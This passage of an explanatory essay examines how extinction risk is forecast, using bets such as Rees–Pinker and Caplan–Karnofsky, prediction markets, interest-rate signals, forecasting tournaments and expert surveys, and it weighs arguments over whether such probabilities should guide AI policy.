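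Martin Rees's 2017 bet with Steven Pinker comes closer to human survival. Rees, who had given our civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century, predicted on the Long Bets website that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, with the six months beginning by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The loser would give $400 to charity.

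Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and that regulations would be about as hard to enforce as drug laws. Pinker replied that no such catastrophe had ever happened. The two successful bioterror attacks he counted had killed five people in total, and a Soviet anthrax leak had killed 66. He also thought very few people want senseless destruction, because otherwise there would be bombings every day.

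COVID-19 then clearly caused enough casualties to meet the bet's threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The outcome therefore depended on where the virus came from. Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker would win if people had caught it from animals, as in earlier epidemics.

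The contract had no rule for deciding this. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) says neither of them had expected a case with such an unclear cause. They quickly agreed that a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won, and that the early consensus in favour of an animal origin wasn't convincing enough to settle the bet. In June 2021, Rees was still discussing whether it was time to choose a winner (Rees, 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*).

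In 2022 Rees and Pinker adopted a new rule, under which Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker says they took the criterion from a Metaculus question. The matching question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), closed with the answer "no", so Pinker won under the new rule.

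But by then both bettors thought Rees had probably been right. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour" of a laboratory origin, and Pinker put its probability at 60%. Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, says that none of the agencies on the list was going to commit either way. Public Health England no longer existed, the Chinese agency could hardly blame a Chinese laboratory, and the US Centers for Disease Control had taken no position.

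The result is therefore almost no evidence about where the virus came from. Suppose that, if the virus came from a laboratory, there was a 5% chance of two agencies saying so in time. Their silence should then lower a 60% belief in a laboratory origin only to about 59%. The stand-in question was useful because it could be settled. Metaculus had also asked the direct question, *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab*, and had to close it as "ambiguous".

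Ridley's own case rests largely on a coincidence. He says that the year before the outbreak, scientists in Wuhan were involved in a plan to insert a particular genetic sequence into the family of bat viruses that includes the COVID-19 virus, and that a virus with that sequence then appeared in the same city. The coincidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone carried out the plan. Pinker says that arguments for an animal origin have also influenced him.

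A clear answer about the origin would still have left most of their disagreement open. If investigators had proved a laboratory accident, it would have confirmed Rees's warning about error but provided little evidence about his other fear, a lone attacker. An animal origin would have shown only that no such disaster happened by 2020. Because Rees gave his prediction a short deadline, someone could share his general fear and still have thought a million casualties by 2020 unlikely.

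### Feast or famine

Bryan Caplan, who paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance in their bet on the end of the world, also has a more conventional bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether for better or worse. Caplan expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity and the internet did.

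Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet on the world's real output. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year through 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. They will adjust both sums for inflation.

A fourfold rise in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. At 3%, which is closer to normal, output would grow only 1.8-fold. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier 20-year period in history. Ignoring interest, he breaks even on average with a one-in-six chance of winning, so he can reasonably take the bet even though he considers winning unlikely.

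The contract also requires Caplan to count anything AI systems build in space for their own purposes, even if official statistics leave it out. Caplan is the judge, and he needs only to find it plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. These provisions make it harder for Karnofsky to lose on a technicality, but he could still narrowly miss a threshold if, as one reader joked, AI raised output to 3.99 times its 2024 level.

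Extinction is the one extreme outcome for which Karnofsky can't be paid. If either man dies before the result is clear, neither pays, though substitute judges will still name a winner. Suppose Karnofsky gives a 20% chance to a boom or a survivable collapse, 10% to extinction and 70% to none of these. His expected gain is 0.2 × $5,000 − 0.7 × $1,000, or $300. If he could collect after extinction, it would be $800.

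Karnofsky would win the same amount whether the economy quadrupled or halved, so a win alone wouldn't show whether he should have been hopeful or afraid. These terms fit his view that AI will be important, for better or worse, but they make the bet a poor test of whether AI threatens human survival.

| Bet | What decides it | Stakes | Result | Wider disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Ehrlich, 1980 | Real price of five metals after ten years | Change in price of a $1,000 basket | Simon received $576.07 | Whether a growing population exhausts its resources |
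| Hansen and Ellsaesser | Record temperatures | $100 | Hansen won | How far people are warming the climate |
| Rees and Pinker, 2017 | Statements by two of 11 health agencies (rule of 2022) | $400 | Pinker won | Whether biotechnology makes mass death likely |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | World output up to 2044 | $5,000 against $1,000 | Open | Whether AI will transform the world |

Writing a contract forces people to replace phrases like "running out" or "getting crazy" with something they can measure, and doing so may show them what they disagree about. But the easier an event is to measure, the less closely it tends to match the original argument. Rees and Pinker had to change their measure after the event, and the outcome of their bet finally depended on whether officials made a statement.

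A bet also compares only two people, and its outcome may be weak evidence of which one forecast better. Rees and Pinker bet at even odds, so Rees might have given the disaster a 55% chance and Pinker 45%. Even an undisputed outcome would then favour the winner by only 1.2 to 1. As with the prepaid bets, small stakes also make it harder to infer what the bettors believe, but some bets are larger. According to *Open Thread 446*, Scott Alexander, who had argued for an animal origin of COVID-19, had a $250,000 bet with supporters of the laboratory theory. Polls of superforecasters decided it, so even this larger bet relied on a substitute for the true answer.

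### What would a share in survival be worth?

Prediction markets could add the opinions of thousands of people. On ordinary questions, someone who thinks an event is more likely than the price implies can expect to profit by buying, and buying pushes the price up.

This mechanism breaks down for extinction. Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays $1 in ten years if humanity is still alive. Ben thinks extinction is ten times as likely as Ada does, but both could otherwise keep their money in a safe investment earning 4% a year, where 68 cents would grow to $1. Both should therefore be willing to pay up to 68 cents for the contract, because extinction would wipe out the investment as well as the contract, just as it would wipe out the optimist's savings in a prepaid bet.

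The price of a contract on human survival can change with the contract's length and the interest paid on it, even if nobody's opinion about extinction changes. An observer who read the price of the ten-year contract as a probability would conclude that traders saw a 32% chance of extinction in that time. For a contract that runs until 2100, the same calculation gives a price of about 5.5 cents, which would suggest that extinction was almost certain. If the exchange paid 4% interest on money held in contracts, both prices would rise to almost $1, which would suggest almost no risk.

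The opposite contract, which pays only if everyone is dead, is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end. A trader might still buy it for two cents, hoping to sell it for five during a scare. As with reciprocal scoring, the result would then depend on what participants expected of each other. The price would follow what traders expected other traders to fear, so it could rise or fall even if the danger stayed the same.

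Metaculus users submit probabilities rather than trade, and the site combines their forecasts. Users earn points and a reputation for accuracy. On 3 July 2019, the site's question on whether there would be zero living humans on 1 January 2100 had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%. If 90% of the forecasters had said exactly 1%, the other 10% would have had to average 71% to produce that mean.

The Metaculus median was the same as the one XPT superforecasters later gave for extinction by 2100. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two groups probably had similar habits of thought. Metaculus's points, like any prize based on the outcome, favour the lowest probability allowed, because forecasters can collect only if humanity survives. A user who wants to raise the alarm can enter 90% and face no penalty until 2100. With the deadline so distant, most people probably enter roughly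 what they believe, but the points give them little reason to think carefully.

Metaculus can properly score forecasts about disasters that leave survivors. In 2025, for example, its forecasters gave a 7% chance that an engineered pandemic would have infected a billion people by five years after AGI arrived. People could score that forecast whether or not the pandemic happened, provided they agreed on when AGI had arrived and whether the virus was engineered. The Rees–Pinker bet shows how hard it might be to agree on a virus's origin.

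Users of the prediction market Manifold trade mainly for play money and reputation. The creator of one Manifold market with a 2030 deadline argued that the possibility of human extinction distorts the price less than people might think, because most traders don't expect the world to end by then and so bet as usual. Manifold was also offering free loans on bets, so long-dated markets tied up less of a trader's balance, and someone who knew the world would end first could borrow freely without ever repaying.

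The loans solve the problem of waiting, but they give a pessimist little reason to trade, because play money buys little that he could enjoy before humanity dies out. Yudkowsky's prepaid bet, by contrast, gave him $100 he could spend. The main reward on Manifold is a record of having been right, and the creator noted that his market "probably will not resolve" if everyone dies.

### The price of a loan

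Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked instead at a market where people already trade very large sums over decades. In work first published in 2023 and later titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they argued that expectations about advanced AI should affect the real interest rate, whether people think AI will enrich humanity or destroy it.

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. Both groups want to lend less and borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

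A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let r be the real interest rate, g the yearly growth in a person's spending, δ the yearly chance of extinction and ρ her impatience, meaning the extra return she wants merely for waiting. Assume that doubling her spending halves the value of another dollar. If she lends a dollar, she gets back 1 + r a year later with probability 1 − δ. She is indifferent between spending and lending when

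1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g) / (1 − δ)

The table uses an impatience of 1% and, except in the last row, growth of 1.5% a year.

| What savers expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No extinction risk | 2.5% |
| 1% chance of extinction in ten years (Ada) | 2.6% |
| 10% chance in ten years (Ben) | 3.6% |
| 50% chance in ten years | 9.9% |
| No extinction risk, but 10% growth a year | 11.1% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term real interest rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to think transformative AI was highly likely within 30 years. By "transformative" they meant AI that would cause either explosive growth or extinction. They also found that, across countries, real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, which supports the part of their theory about growth. They argued that anyone who still expected such AI soon should think interest rates were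 too low and could try to profit by borrowing cheaply or betting against long-term bonds.

The test is best at detecting extreme views. If most investors had thought there was a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, real interest rates near 2% would be very hard to explain. But the test can hardly detect the probabilities in most surveys. A 10% chance of extinction over 30 years adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the rate. Government debt, central banks and an ageing population can easily change the rate by more than that, and nobody can measure their effects precisely enough to isolate the effect of extinction risk.

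Low interest rates also reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong. In most markets, people who know better can profit by correcting a wrong price. But someone who bets against bonds because she fears extinction will profit only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the gains. If the disaster comes without warning, she never gets paid, and if the fear takes ten years to spread, she may run out of money first. Buying shares in AI companies is easier, but that is a bet on AI becoming important, not on it becoming deadly. Market prices should therefore be a better guide to a coming boom than to a coming extinction.

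People may not respond to AI as the model assumes. A worker who expects a machine to take her job in five years may save more, which pushes interest rates down. If the gains from AI went mostly to a few owners, the average saver would have no reason to spend more in advance. Some people might spend less so they can fund safety research, and others might never think about extinction when they choose a pension.

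Higher rates would be ambiguous too, because both fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth would raise them, just as Karnofsky could win his bet through either a boom or a collapse. Heavy borrowing to build data centres would also raise rates, even if every lender expected humanity to survive.

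## Which methods are more reliable, and should policy use the numbers?

Forecasting methods can be compared by how they produce their numbers and how they have done on questions whose answers are now known, but nobody can rank them by how well they predict human extinction. The table rates six methods as sources of forecasts about extinction or similar catastrophes. The ratings are rough judgements, for the reasons given below.

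| Method | Clarity of the event | Selection of participants | Reward for accuracy | Stability under rewording | Chance of feedback | Record on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual statements | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Surveys | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi panels | Medium | Low | Low | Untested | Medium | Untested |
| Tournaments | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
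| Bets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Markets | Medium | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The methods differ in how clearly they define what is being predicted. A p(doom) given in an interview often has no deadline or definition. ESPAI uses fixed wording for all respondents, but its questions combine extinction with disempowerment and mostly set no deadline. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues set a five-year deadline but counted a million deaths and lasting damage to democracy as the same kind of event. The XPT's organisers spent six months on definitions. Bettors and market operators also have to be specific, but the terms of Rees and Pinker's bet didn't cover a virus of disputed origin, and Metaculus closed its question about the virus's origin as ambiguous.

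The methods differ in how they select people. Speakers and journalists decide which individual statements become known. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact from six publication venues, but only about a tenth replied in 2024. Delphi organisers choose their panel, so its answers don't represent any wider group. The XPT's experts were a convenience sample, but its superforecasters had qualified through their measured forecasting accuracy. Almost anyone can bet or trade, and some bettors, such as Colbourn, want publicity.

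Participants in interviews, surveys and Delphi panels don't normally earn more for a better forecast. The XPT paid forecasters for accuracy on short-range questions and used reciprocal scoring for the rest. Prepaid bets involve real money, but often not much. Markets reward accuracy well on ordinary questions but not on extinction, because nobody could collect.

Estimates from these methods are not always stable. Members of the public gave 5% in one answer format and 1 in 30 million in another. The XPT medians for AI fell by less than half when a later survey left out the tournament's definition of extinction, although not everyone answered the second time. The terms of a bet or market matter as much as the wording of a survey. The same promise to repay double implied a much higher break-even risk for Colbourn than for Yudkowsky, because Colbourn had to repay far sooner. An individual's stated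 estimate can also change without any rewording, as Armstrong's did during a single interview.

**Feedback and track record.** Markets give frequent feedback because they settle questions often, while a bettor may wait ten years for one result. On the XPT questions that had come due by mid-2025, participants did far better than the public but no better than a trend line. ESPAI's forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, so at least one of those dates was badly wrong. Research cited in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found that markets are fairly well calibrated on questions that close soon but biased on distant ones.

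Forecasting tournaments are the most reliable method overall, mainly because of their procedures. Their record so far covers only events up to three years ahead, so it provides weak reason to trust their figures for 2100.

### Judgement, models and base rates

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods on four criteria. They judged how well each method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it measures doubt and corrects bias (uncertainty), whether a small research group could use it (accessibility), and how much it helps policymakers (utility).

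| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Delphi panels and similar methods | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
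| Weighting forecasters by their record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Doomsday argument and similar reasoning | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |

These criteria differ from the six above. Accessibility matters to a team choosing a method but not to a reader deciding whether to believe a number. Rewards and rewording have no separate ratings.

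Detailed models rank first for reliability, with structured elicitation close behind. Base rates, meaning how often something has happened before, rank below opinion surveys. People can interpret the same history in different ways, so past frequencies are less objective than they look. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of it escaping, yet the results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

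The ranking is of little help for AI, because every AI estimate in the review relied on opinion. Nobody had yet applied a Bayesian network, which links events through conditional probabilities, directly to existential risk. For AI, Beard and colleagues instead recommended more structured elicitation of opinions. The XPT and the Delphi study have since used this approach, but the final estimates of extinction risk from AI by the XPT's two groups still differed eightfold.

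Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and utility tend to rate poorly for accessibility, so better estimates usually take more work. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers could easily improve both quality and accessibility. For example, a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few researchers who publish extinction estimates mention having done any.

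Baum also separates the probability of a disaster from its severity. If P₁ is the chance of a nuclear war and P₂ is the chance that such a war would kill everyone, the risk of extinction from nuclear war is P₁ × P₂. The XPT superforecasters' medians imply a P₂ of about 1.9% for a war large enough to be a global catastrophe. Historical near misses can help estimate P₁, but they provide little information about P₂, which depends on how survivors would cope.

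Records of smaller disasters have another weakness when they are used to estimate the risk from AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk. But that estimate would be based on current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

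### Do the methods agree about the same event?

Some of the widest gaps between published figures come from differences in the event being predicted. For example, LEAP set a far higher death toll for a catastrophe than the Delphi study did. Other wide gaps, such as the one between ESPAI's researchers and the people attending the summit on existential security, probably come mainly from differences in who was sampled.

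The 2008 Oxford conference survey and the XPT asked about nearly the same event, human extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction | 2008 survey | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 19% | 6% | 1% |

The survey's figures are about two to three times those of the XPT's experts. Its forecasts covered 14 more years, but assuming a constant annual risk, removing those years would only lower its 5% for AI to 4.3%. Within the XPT, the experts' figures are six to eight times the superforecasters'. In these comparisons, who answered mattered more than whether they filled in a questionnaire or debated for months. The Metaculus median for extinction from any cause was 1%, the same as the superforecasters'.

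The gap is larger for engineered pandemics. The estimate was 2% in the Oxford survey and 0.01% among the superforecasters, who never debated the question. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of extinction from bioweapons in three ways, using the Oxford figure, earlier risk assessments and simple models. It describes the survey figure as highly subjective, the models as more objective but less direct, and all the results as rough approximations.

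Accounting for different deadlines can make a disagreement look bigger. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 at over 10%. In the XPT, AI experts put the chance by 2050 at 1.1% and superforecasters put it at 0.03%, even though that deadline allows 14 more years for it to happen. They made those forecasts in 2022, so some of the difference may come from developments in AI since then.

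Differences in definition can't explain all of the disagreement, because the sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 debate forecast the same event by the same deadline and still ended at 0.12% and 20% respectively.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton University, think governments should disregard such estimates for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

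Induction relies on similar past events. For example, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. People have proposed comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction requires a reliable theory of how the event would happen. Most risks lack one, but asteroids are an exception because the process is purely physical. Researchers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would end agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

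The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't support it, because someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting an alien landing. They add that ordinary records can't reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first has the better logarithmic score.

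The number is so large partly because only one event in a hundred falls in the range where the two differ. A test of only rare events would work much faster. If one forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events, another gave one in a million, and none of the events happened, that outcome would be about 20 times as likely under the second forecaster's probabilities. But these would have to be events like dam failures, and nobody knows whether skill at forecasting those carries over to AI. The lack of comparable events is therefore a better objection than the difficulty of scoring.

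Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle is defensible for lawmaking, but it doesn't affect how large the risk actually is.

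Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a democratic government should be able to explain its restrictions to the people they burden. A company told to keep its AI model private could reasonably ask where the 10% came from. In October 2026 they republished the essay and said in a preface that newer estimates were no more rigorous. They still support forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where people can check the results.

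### Policies already contain guesses

Katja Grace defends the AI Impacts survey by arguing that governments have to guess about the future anyway, and her argument also applies here. She doesn't ask them to act on the exact figures, which she thinks are often better treated as a reason for urgent further analysis.

*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on assessing risk in public decisions, makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against its 1986 launch, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. NASA still had to decide whether to launch, and the available evidence included rough expert judgement.

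Grace's argument shows that governments can't avoid judgements about risk, but not that they should use a particular percentage. The *Challenger* engineers could also name the part they feared would fail and explain why, so NASA could have learned much more from them than a minister can learn from reading that the median researcher said 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty, because they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would make it worse.

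### When would a different number change the decision?

The writer Richard Hanania looked at ESPAI's 2024 results, where the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%, and concluded that the field couldn't agree on anything. A commenter on his article argued that the disagreement may not matter much, because policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. Both are high enough to justify trying to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

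A simple calculation can test this. Let p be the probability of extinction without a new policy, f the share of that risk a policy removes, L the loss if everyone dies, and C the policy's cost. The expected gain from the policy is

p × f × L − C

Suppose that 8 billion people are at risk and that governments would pay $1 million to prevent one death, so L is $8,000 trillion. They can choose one of three invented policies:

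- Safety testing costs $0.1 trillion and removes 10% of the risk.
- A long pause in AI development costs $50 trillion and removes 50%.
- A lasting ban costs $600 trillion and removes 75%.

The table shows the expected gain in trillions of dollars.

| Risk without a policy | Testing | Pause | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.02 | −50 | −599 | None |
| 0.38% | 3 | −35 | −577 | Testing |
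| 2% | 16 | 30 | −480 | Pause |
| 3% | 24 | 70 | −420 | Pause |
| 17% | 136 | 630 | 420 | Pause |
| 50% | 400 | 1,950 | 2,400 | Ban |

With these figures the comment is right, because the pause is best at both 2% and 17%. But the XPT's two groups would disagree, because testing alone is best at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and a pause is best at the experts' 3%. The better of those two policies changes at about 1.6%, so a more accurate estimate would be valuable if the true risk might lie on either side of that figure. Testing is worthwhile at any risk above 0.0125%, which is far below both groups' medians. This fits Baum's view that putting a number on a risk is important only when it affects a decision.

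The result also depends on how well the policies work. If a pause removed only 5% of the risk, testing would be best at 2% and the ban at 17%, so the two probabilities would no longer lead to the same choice. If a pause increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to do, no value of p could justify it. Most surveys of extinction risk ask about p but not f, although an error in either changes the expected gain in the same way.

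The best policy also depends on how much value is placed on survival. Someone who counted a thousand future people for every person alive today would multiply L by about a thousand, and the ban would then be best even at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, also find it hard to justify expected-value methods under so much uncertainty. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, but this answers the comparison with Pascal's wager only for someone who already gives those claims some weight.

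A policy can still be worth adopting if it is useful for other reasons. Testing an AI system might prevent an expensive cyberattack even if the risk of extinction were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, so they and Grace could support some of the same measures while disagreeing about the surveys' value.

### What are such forecasts for?

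Harford says that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, such as making small talk, attracting attention or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising his successful predictions, although his method wasn't especially good. Harford wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

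Readers can also misunderstand what a speaker means by a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower.

Beard and colleagues recommend reporting how likely something is separately from how confident the experts are in that estimate, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An asteroid specialist and an AI specialist might both give a risk of 1 in 1,000, the first with high confidence and the second with very little. A government might act on the asteroid estimate straight away and pay for more research on the AI one.

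Even an accurate probability can leave out what a decision-maker needs. Harford describes a large mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 3% would still need to know how the disaster might happen, because measures against engineered viruses would do little to stop an AI system from taking over a power grid.
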